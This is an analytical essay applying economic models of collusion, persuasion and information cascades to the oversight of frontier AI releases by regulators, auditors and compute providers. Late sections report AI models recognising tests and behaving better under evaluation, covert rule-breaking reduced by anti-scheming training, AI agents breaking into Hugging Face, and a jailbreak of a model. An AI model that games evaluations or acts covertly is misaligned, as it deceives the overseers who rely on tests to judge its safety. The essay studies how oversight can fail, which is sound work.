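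The main example in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) is a worker who makes parts and an engineer who inspects a sample for faults. If the engineer earns a fixed wage and the worker can give him nothing, he has no reason to lie, and the owner learns as much as if she had inspected the parts herself. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain. In this extreme case the engineer is useless to the owner, and she would not hire him. Tirole notes that the owner can do better if she later observes something related to the true quality, because she can make the engineer's pay depend on it. A regulator's superiors can do this for common, visible failures, but not for a disaster that happens once, after the officials responsible have retired.

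Tirole expects most secret rewards to take forms other than money. A developer might offer an official a job after leaving office, or give an agency early use of a valuable model. Such favours may cost the giver far more than they are worth to the receiver. But the companies in the example have so much to gain that a favour could work even if the regulator received only 11 cents of value for every dollar spent on it. Individual officials may bear even less of the harm than their agency does, so they may accept a smaller reward.

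A supervisor can also collude by not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what he found from one who takes payment to stop monitoring. An AI evaluator can leave out a test for biological weapons without misreporting any result. If the rules do not specify which tests to run, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the evaluator was colluding or just short of time.

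According to Tirole, long relationships make collusion easier because each side can return favours later. He sees this as one reason governments move civil servants between posts and large organisations rely on impersonal rules. Both remedies are awkward for AI because officials need time to learn how a developer tests its models, and rules written for earlier models may not cover the dangers of newer ones.

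Regulators can be captured, meaning they come to serve the interests of the firms they regulate, without any such agreement. Officials who rely on developers for information and future jobs may gradually adopt their outlook. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider regulators who identify with the industry. In their model, public hearings give watchdog groups a chance to change a proposed rule, and the value of this check depends on how effective the groups are. Such groups would struggle to object to the American review framework because the White House has not published it.

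A captured regulator may also wrongly block models if one developer can turn it against another. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear of AI for regulatory capture. If he were right, the company would welcome strict rules because they held back its competitors. The accusation is hard to assess because a company that sincerely believed AI was dangerous would also ask for strict rules.

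### Whether splitting the regulator helps

One response to collusion is to divide a regulator's work among several agencies. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows in a theoretical model that this can protect against capture even if none of the agencies is public-spirited. Each agency then has less information and less discretion, so it can do less harm in pursuing its own interest.

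The argument depends on what each agency knows. A single regulator that has seen all the evidence can work out how much its silence is worth to a firm and demand a bribe to match. An agency that has seen only part of the evidence has to guess, and the firm may refuse if the agency asks for too much. To be sure the firm will agree, whatever the other evidence shows, the agency has to ask for a smaller bribe. The public can then keep the agency honest with a smaller reward.

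A separate calculation shows that the number of people companies must win over also matters. Suppose every agency has a veto and loses $0.75 billion by approving the dangerous model. Each agency has a 70% chance of accepting a favour that covers its loss. If any agency refuses, it exposes the attempt, which costs the companies $5 billion. The companies provide the favours only if every agency accepts.

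| Agencies that must agree | Companies' expected gain if agencies decide independently | Companies' expected gain if all accept or all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.9bn | $2.9bn |
| 2 | $0.1bn | $2.4bn |
| 3 | −$1.7bn | $1.8bn |

If three agencies decide independently, the companies would do better not to try to win them over. If the agencies all respond to influence in the same way, adding agencies only makes the companies spend more, which they can afford to do. That could happen if the agencies' officials all hoped to work for the same developers, or if one politician could overrule them all. The American agencies that reviewed models in 2026 belonged to one administration, so a company that won the president's support might not need to persuade the Commerce Department and the NSA separately.

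A government could also split its regulator without making collusion more expensive. If two agencies replaced the regulator that bore 5% of the harm, and each received half of its benefit and bore half of its harm, each would lose $0.375 billion by approving. The companies would still need $0.75 billion to compensate them both. Splitting raises the price only if each new agency is held responsible for more than its share of the harm.

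Laffont and Martimort's result holds in different versions of their model only if regulators make what they call "safe" offers, meaning offers that the firm accepts whatever its private characteristics. A greedier regulator might demand a larger bribe, knowing that some firms would refuse, and separation might not help in that case. The condition is hard to check because people who take bribes rarely describe how they negotiated.

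In a related model in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999), having two regulators reduces the extra profit a firm earns from its private information, but also makes regulation less efficient. These models support splitting a regulator when collusion is a serious danger and the agencies are truly separate, but they give little reason to add an agency when the same people would make the decision anyway.

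### Auditors whom the audited company pays

The best evidence on conflicts of interest among checkers comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures air and water pollution. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

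The system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. A proper audit at most plants cost far more, so some auditors were presumably inventing their measurements.

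The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants under the old system said they paid.
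- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to make false reports, cutting the rate to about 6%. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from selecting better auditors.

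Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at the plants under the new system had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants that greatly exceeded the limits.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could simply keep the money, and one facing repeat measurements would still have a reason to be lenient if plants could choose whom to hire next year. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

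AI companies are about to create much the same conflict of interest, because each signatory to the White House accord will hire its own external auditor. The market is also much smaller than Gujarat's. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client was a modest setback. The accord has six signatories, so an auditor that angered one could lose a sixth of the available clients, and might also worry that the other five would hear about it.

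A similar reform for AI would have developers pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to pay the auditors it assigned. A second team would rerun some of the tests without warning. If it repeated 20% of them at random, an auditor who falsified one result would have an 80% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsified ten would have only an 11% chance. Random checks would therefore deter widespread cheating more than a single lie about the most important test, so the second team should always repeat the tests that could block a release.

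Two differences would make such a reform harder than in Gujarat. There, the auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same instruments and compared their readings with a legal limit. Two honest AI evaluators may disagree because one is better at getting a model to show dangerous behaviour, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of dishonesty. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity, while an auditor under the accord has no such regulator behind it.

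### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Compute providers may have an even stronger interest in a model's success than auditors do, and Amazon is the clearest example. Amazon's first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), records a gain of $4.5 billion, mainly from converting some of its loans to Anthropic into shares, and another $12.3 billion from increases in the value of private investments, again mainly Anthropic. Together these gains came to 42% of Amazon's pre-tax profit for the quarter. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) reports that Amazon valued its non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic at $32 billion at the end of March, up from $14.8 billion three months earlier.

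Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic went beyond its shares. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the $8 billion it had invested was worth more than $70 billion. It invested another $10 billion in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for that quarter, most of which Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) attribute to Anthropic.

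Anthropic has also committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic*, and Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon told Fortune that the investment and the commercial relationship are separate. They may have separate contracts and managers, but Amazon's shareholders gain from both when Anthropic's models sell well.

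All this gives Amazon a large *s* in the approval condition, so it should want Anthropic's models on the market. Yet Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials about Fable 5. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

Amazon may have expected to bear more of the harm than the example allows. A model that helped hackers could endanger the businesses and governments that keep their data on Amazon's cloud. With the example's figures, a provider that bore more than 8% of the harm would object to the release. Amazon's statement offers only vague support for this. The company said that governments often ask for its security advice because it serves so many public and private customers.

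Amazon's stake in Anthropic could have given it a reason to speak up. Suppose there was a 5% chance that someone would use Fable 5 in an attack that halved the value of a $70 billion stake, for an expected loss of $1.75 billion. If Amazon expected a warning to lead to a quick repair that lowered the stake's value by only 1%, or $0.7 billion, it would do better to warn. An investor who plans to hold shares for years has more reason to warn than one who expects to sell them next month.

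The government may also have asked for Amazon's opinion. Nolan writes that it's unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative, but a source told Politico that officials had requested feedback. Amazon sells cloud services to the government, so it would have found it awkward to hide a problem after such a request. If this account is right, the episode is better evidence that asking an investor is useful than that an investor would report a problem unprompted.

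Amazon may instead have wanted to show Anthropic how much it depended on Amazon's goodwill, or to help other customers. Amazon sells its own AI models, and OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027. But the withdrawal was an expensive way to gain an advantage, because it interrupted Amazon's own cloud business and threatened one of its most valuable investments. Other companies also contacted officials, so a private quarrel between Amazon and Anthropic is less likely to be the whole explanation, though some of those companies may have been Anthropic's competitors.

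Self-protection and a government request seem more plausible explanations than sabotage, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure. Jassy may have hoped for a repair and not expected the worldwide shutdown that followed. His warning therefore doesn't show whether Amazon would have stopped the release if the decision had been its own.

Amazon also risked less by warning the government than it would have by refusing to run Fable 5. A refusal would have put its contract with Anthropic at risk and made Amazon responsible for the decision, while the warning passed that responsibility to officials. Amazon couldn't have stopped the launch as a shareholder, because its preferred shares carry no votes. A provider with a large stake may therefore be more useful as a source of information than as a veto holder, if someone else has the power to act.

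Amazon's warning is strong evidence that a large stake does not guarantee silence, but a single case can't show how often a stake keeps investors quiet. If another cloud company found a similar flaw in a developer it partly owned and said nothing, the public would probably never know.

### When each checker relies on the others

Checkers with no financial interest in a release may still shirk. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at American nuclear sites, as many experts proposed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure. A single error can defeat several guards at once, guards may shirk because they expect others to do the work, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

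Suppose a thorough test of a model always reveals any danger but takes 1 unit of the checker's time and money. If nobody tests the model, each checker expects to lose 5 units from the damage to its reputation. A single checker would always run the test, but with two or more, each would prefer that another run it. In the equilibrium where all behave alike, each checker skips the test just often enough that the others are indifferent between testing and skipping. If there are *n* checkers and each skips with probability *x*, then 5*x*ⁿ⁻¹ = 1.

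| Checkers | Chance that a given checker skips the test | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Ten checkers are less reliable than one in this example, although each would have run the test if they were the only checker. This result depends on the test being perfect. If it sometimes missed a danger, a second test would add something, and the extra checkers might be worth having despite their lower effort. In other equilibria, one checker always runs the test and the others never do. The group can reach one of these if everyone knows whose job the test is, so a rule naming the responsible checker can help more than adding another checker.

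Developers may respond as Sagan expected managers to. Suppose 4% of a careful developer's models are dangerous, and a government begins checking them and catches 80% of the dangerous ones. If the developer then relaxes and 20% of its models are dangerous, the public is no safer than before the checks, because the government misses a fifth of the dangerous models, which is again 4% of the total.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is among AI reviewers. Sagan's argument implies that anyone who adds a checker should find out what the others will stop doing, not that extra checkers are generally useless.

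Under the accord, an external auditor could assume that the company's internal team had run the hardest tests, and the board committee could assume that the auditor had repeated them. A published list of who ran each test would make this neglect easier to spot.

Governments could reduce shirking by giving each agency a different task, such as cyberattacks for one and biological weapons for another. Neither could then leave its work to the other. But a developer whose model was dangerous only for its hacking skills would then need to win over just the cyber agency. Two agencies that tested for the same danger would be harder to corrupt, but more tempted to rely on each other. A compromise is to make one agency responsible for each danger and have a second agency repeat a random sample of its tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

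## When those who must approve rely on the same information

Checkers who are honest, diligent and free of any financial stake can still all make the same mistake if they all learn about a model from its developer. The developer's staff choose the tests, run them and write up the results. The board depends on what those staff report, a compute provider learns what its contract entitles it to know, and a regulator often needs the developer's help to understand the model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers reveal little about their safety practices. This leaves safety verification largely to the companies themselves and to evaluators they hire to test the finished product.

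Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into computer networks but gives it only ten minutes for each attempt. The model fails, although it would have succeeded given a day. The developer truthfully reports the failure, and the board, the provider and the regulator all rely on that result and approve the release. One testing mistake, made before anyone outside the company had seen the model, made all three vetoes ineffective. This is the kind of common-cause failure that kept wrongful approvals from falling below a minimum in the earlier calculations.

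Leaving out a test has the same effect, even when nobody intends it. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted even though the operators followed the formal procedures.

Outside reviewers often depend on the developer for information too. During the government's tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's experts were available to answer questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in early 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included a less redacted version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. These materials let METR check Anthropic's reasoning but would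 not have revealed errors in measurements that only Anthropic had taken.

### A test designed to win approval

A developer can also exploit its control over testing without lying. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how far one person can sway a rational decision-maker by choosing which evidence to gather. In their example, a prosecutor must report an investigation's full results to a judge, but decides which witnesses to call and forensic tests to order. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can design one that leads to convictions in 60%, even though the judge knows it was designed to maximize convictions.

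For AI, suppose that 30% of models are safe and that a regulator approves a model if it is at least 50% confident that the model is safe. Without a test, the regulator blocks every model. The developer designs a test that all safe models and three in seven dangerous models pass. The results for 100 models are as follows.

| Test result | Safe models | Dangerous models | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
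| Pass | 30 | 30 | Approves |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | Blocks |

The regulator approves 60 models, half of them dangerous. It reasoned correctly, because a model that passes does have a 50% chance of being safe.

The developer cannot do any better than this. Over all models, the regulator's average confidence must equal the true share of safe ones, 30%. If it approves a share *A* of models and needs confidence *t* each time, then *A* × *t* cannot be more than 0.3. In general, if *s* is the share of models that are safe and *s* is below *t*, the highest possible approval rate is

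*A* = *s*/*t*.

In this example, the test is worth nothing to the regulator. The regulator is exactly indifferent between approving and blocking each model it approves, so it would have done equally well by blocking all models. If it looked back over its decisions, it might still conclude that the test was a good one, because every model it blocked was dangerous.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer cannot hide or alter a result and that the regulator knows how the test works. Real developers may have more freedom, because an outsider can't easily tell how many dangerous models a test would miss. A tester chooses how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and what score counts as a pass, and there are respectable reasons, such as cost, to choose a weaker test.

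A test the developer does not control helps far more than another review of the developer's results. Suppose the regulator runs its own test, which passes every safe model and catches 80% of dangerous ones. Of the 100 models, all 30 safe ones and 14 of the 70 dangerous ones pass. The regulator approves these 44 even if the developer's test adds no information, and fewer than half as many dangerous models are released as before.

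### Several approvers and one test

Now suppose that a board, a compute provider and a regulator must all approve, and that each requires 50% confidence. All three see the same test result, so they reach the same conclusion, and the developer wins approval for 60 models in 100, as it did with a single approver. If one of the three requires 90% confidence, the developer needs a more accurate test, and approvals fall to 33 in 100.

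| Confidence the strictest approver requires | Models approved | Share of approved models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 33% | 10% |
| 100% | 30% | 0% |

The regulator in the release game, which gained 5 from a safe release and lost 20 from a dangerous one, would be in the second row.

Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, proved the general result that if all the approvers care about the same facts, a sender who controls the evidence does exactly as well as if it faced the strictest one alone. The other approvers benefit because the strictest one forces the sender to provide better evidence. This resembles Tsebelis's finding about absorbed veto players, but here the lenient approvers add no further constraint on the sender even if the facts are uncertain, because their decisions depend on the same facts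 as the strictest approver's.

The approvers may instead care about different dangers. Suppose one agency judges the risk of cyberattacks and another the risk of biological weapons, 30% of models are safe in each respect, and the two dangers are unrelated. Each agency approves a model if the evidence suggests at least a 50% chance that it is free of the danger the agency judges. If each agency sees evidence only about its own danger, the developer can win each approval at most 60% of the time, and both only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). A single test covering both dangers would raise that to 60%. The developer could pass the 51% of models that are safe in at least one respect, plus another 9% that are safe in neither, and half of the approved models would still be free of each danger.

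The dangers of a real model are probably related, since a more capable model tends to be better at many things. Bardhi and Guo find that when each approver sees evidence only about its own concern, the sender's best plan can divide them into up to three groups. The strictest learn the full truth about their concern, some in the middle learn part of it, and the most lenient approve everything. These "rubber-stampers" act rationally, because a strict colleague's approval makes it more likely that the project is good for them too. Someone who counted approvals would therefore overestimate how many people had examined the model.

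Bardhi and Guo's work also complicates the earlier argument for requiring two approvals out of three. Under that rule, a developer that can show each checker different evidence can win approval for every model. The developer gives all three checkers favourable evidence about every dangerous model, but only two of them favourable evidence about a few safe models. A checker's vote matters only when exactly one of the others approves. If the checker has favourable evidence, this happens only when the model is safe, so it approves. If the developer showed all three the same evidence, the approval rate would fall back to 60%. The two-out-of-three rule therefore suits checkers who run their own tests better than checkers who depend on the developer.

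All these results assume honest reporting. In *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, Li and Xu (2024) allow the party that runs the test to lie about the outcome. They find that the best test then has only two results, one that leads the party to propose the project and one that leads it to give up. If several results led to a proposal, the party would always report the most persuasive one. When several other parties must agree, it again needs to persuade only the one least likely to do so.

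Li and Xu's tester is credible because it would itself prefer to abandon some projects. The developer in the release game gained from releasing even a dangerous model, so it would report a pass every time and the regulator would learn nothing. Liability large enough to turn that gain into a loss would make the developer's test reports credible, just as it did the developer's applications.

### When silence counts as bad news

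A developer that cannot safely lie may still keep quiet about bad results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this may not work. Suppose a model has a safety score from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the developer can either prove the score or say nothing. If every developer said nothing, a regulator would assume the average, 3. Developers with scores of 4 and 5 would do better to reveal them. That leaves an average of 2 among the silent, so a developer with a 3 would speak up, and then one with a 2. In the end the regulator treats silence as a 1. Economists call this unravelling.

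This depends on the regulator knowing that the developer has a score. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, and that a developer who didn't run it cannot prove that. Developers with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and pass for those who never ran the test, and the regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is about 2.6. A public list of required tests would remove the excuse of not having run one. A rule that developers must register each test before running it would also help, since a registered test with no published result would look suspicious.

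Confidentiality gives developers another excuse for silence. A developer may withhold a result because the result is alarming or because publishing it would help criminals, and an outsider cannot tell which. The regulator also has to be suspicious enough of silence. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that participants with unfavourable information often withheld it, and that many recipients were not suspicious enough when they did (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021).

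Even complete disclosure would not solve the problem in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. In a review of later work, Kamenica (2019) describes a version in which the sender publicly chooses how much to find out, learns the result privately and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. The outcomes are the same as in the original model. A developer in the sender's position can reveal everything it knows and still win approval 60% of the time, because it decided how much to find out in the first place.

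### Following earlier approvals

Approvers who have their own evidence can end up ignoring it if they decide one after another. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described this effect, which economists now call an information cascade. Each person sees what earlier people decided but not why, and at some point those decisions outweigh anything one person could learn alone.

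The checkers from the earlier jury example show how this happens. One model in five is dangerous. Dangerous models fail a checker's test 80% of the time and safe ones 10%, and a checker approves if the chance of danger is below 20%. The first checker follows its test. The second does too, because a failed test would raise the chance of danger to 31% despite the first approval. But after two approvals, even a failed test leaves the chance of danger at only 9%, so the third checker approves whatever its test shows.

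The fourth checker sees three approvals, but it knows that the third checker would have approved whatever its test showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also approves whatever its own test shows, as does every later checker. A chain of ten lets through 4% of dangerous models, the same share as a chain of two. If all ten checkers followed their tests, they would let through almost none.

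Sharing the test results would break this chain. If the fourth checker's test also failed, and the checker knew that the third's had failed, it would put the chance of danger at 44% and block the model. When the checkers share only their decisions, eight failed tests in a row could go unnoticed.

In a chain of vetoes, cascades can cause wrongful approvals but not wrongful blocks, unless the developer resubmits a rejected model. A veto ends the process, so later checkers see a model only if everyone before them approved it, and they have no refusals to copy. This makes cascades more dangerous in one respect than in the standard theory, where people can follow one another into a wrong refusal as easily as into a wrong acceptance.

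Laboratory evidence supports the basic theory. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, asked students to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. Each student saw one ball privately and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made one possible. Some were wrong because the first few students happened to see misleading balls.

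Giving people more time doesn't necessarily help. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models a group whose members keep receiving new private evidence and watching one another's actions. Once the group agrees on a wrong action, it can stay wrong for a long time even when every member's own evidence points against it. If the evidence follows a bell curve, four people who share their evidence eventually learn faster than a group of any size whose members see only each other's actions, so in a group of 40, actions would transmit at most a tenth of what the members know.

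Regulators could attach test data, including transcripts, to every approval so that other agencies can see which attacks the testers tried. An agency told only that another government "tested" a model may give the approval too much weight. A fresh test can also reveal more, as when Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 that the government testers had not reported.

Sharing data helps only if the agencies that must approve gather some of it themselves. If ten agencies study the same transcripts from the developer, they have one body of evidence, however freely they discuss it.

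### Separate checkers who make the same mistakes

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) that people who work independently can still make related mistakes. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the result that most versions produced. This works well if the teams make unrelated errors.

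Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the rest gave correct answers more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as unrelated errors would have produced. In two cases eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same parts.

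Language models also make similar mistakes, which matters if reviewers use them to read test results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same design, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

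*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher scores to models that make mistakes like its own. A regulator that used a developer's model to review that developer's next model might therefore miss the faults the two models share. Using a rival's model would probably help, but evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that it would help less as models improve.

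Reviewers have already had to rely on AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site and too much material to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. If several reviewers used similar agents on the same records, their agreement would be weak evidence that they had missed nothing.

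### What outside evaluators could see in 2026

Outside testers often used to test only a model's final checkpoint (the last version saved during training), shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which is an evaluator and has an interest in wider access, argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and restricts a model, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

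Outside evaluators' access varied before the companies promised to widen it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which supplement the company's own tests. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had let the UK AI Security Institute examine its safeguards against biological misuse with some of them switched off. It also said that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent, and that OpenAI had then fixed them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models in the first months of 2026, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

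In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic began on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

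| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Apollo publishes, but OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information |

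OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), NPR judged it much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview, and that Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the four assessors good choices but concluded that their access falls short of the promise. He also thought it plausible that the programme satisfies the weaker White House accord.

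Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. A regulator could then receive a conclusion without its evidence, which is the kind of information that starts cascades. Apollo can explain how a redaction limits its conclusions, and METR can publicly question redactions at Anthropic without revealing what the company withheld. These rights let readers know that information is missing, so they can be suspicious of the omission.

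Similarly, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. But an employee who knows about a problem that left no written trace may have no way to get it into the report.

OpenAI has given its assessors different jobs. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will examine gaps in the company's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Together they may find more than four teams doing the same work would, but nobody will repeat most of their measurements, so four favourable reports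 would not amount to four independent judgments that a model is safe.

These arrangements are still better than reading the developer's summary. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within its chosen training run, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The value to a veto holder also depends on timing. Apollo's team will work at OpenAI for four months, and a report that arrives after a model's release can support withdrawing the model but is too late for a veto.

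### Models that recognise tests

Even evaluators who run separate tests and have no ties to the developer can all be misled in the same way, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This problem is known as evaluation awareness.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured the first half of this problem. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would identify the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 83% figure probably understates what current ones can do.

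Recognising a test is harmless unless it changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether it does in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the trained models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. By altering that reasoning, the researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, though the experiment can't show exactly how much.

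Checkers who work honestly and separately can all miss the same problem if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, a checker who runs 100 trials has a 63% chance of seeing the problem, and three such checkers together have a 95% chance. Now suppose the model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. One checker's chance falls to about 10%, and the three checkers' combined chance falls to 26%.

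Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but developers keep training models that are better at telling tests from real use. Goodfire's methods might let evaluators search a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Evaluators can also examine what a model did in real work, and Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use. This avoids artificial tests, but Apollo will still depend on OpenAI, whose monitoring systems produce many of the records it will examine.

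## Rival developers, open weights and internal use

Better tests and independent evaluators help only with developers that submit to them. Even if every developer faces good checks, the public is exposed to mistakes in all of those checks. Three checkers with independent errors all approved a dangerous model with a probability of 0.008 in the earlier example. If ten developers each try to release a dangerous model, and each faces three such checkers, the chance that at least one model gets through is

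1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰ = 7.7%.

If 10% of dangerous models fool everyone, each attempt has a 10.1% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%.

This assumes that the ten attempts are independent. Developers often copy one another's methods, so their models might all share the undetectable fault or all lack it. The chance that at least one gets through would then be only 11%, but in about nine out of ten of those cases, all ten would. On average, about one dangerous model reaches the public whether or not the attempts are independent.

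The developer with the weakest checks adds the most risk. If ten developers each have a dangerous model and each checker wrongly approves 20% of such models, the chance of at least one being released is 26% when nine developers need approval from all three of their independent checkers and the tenth needs approval from only one. Perfect checks on the other nine would lower that chance only to 20%.

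### A race between developers

Competition can also change how careful each developer is. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a "race to the bottom" in which companies keep cutting safety spending until winning is barely worth it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already worked out how far such a race might go.

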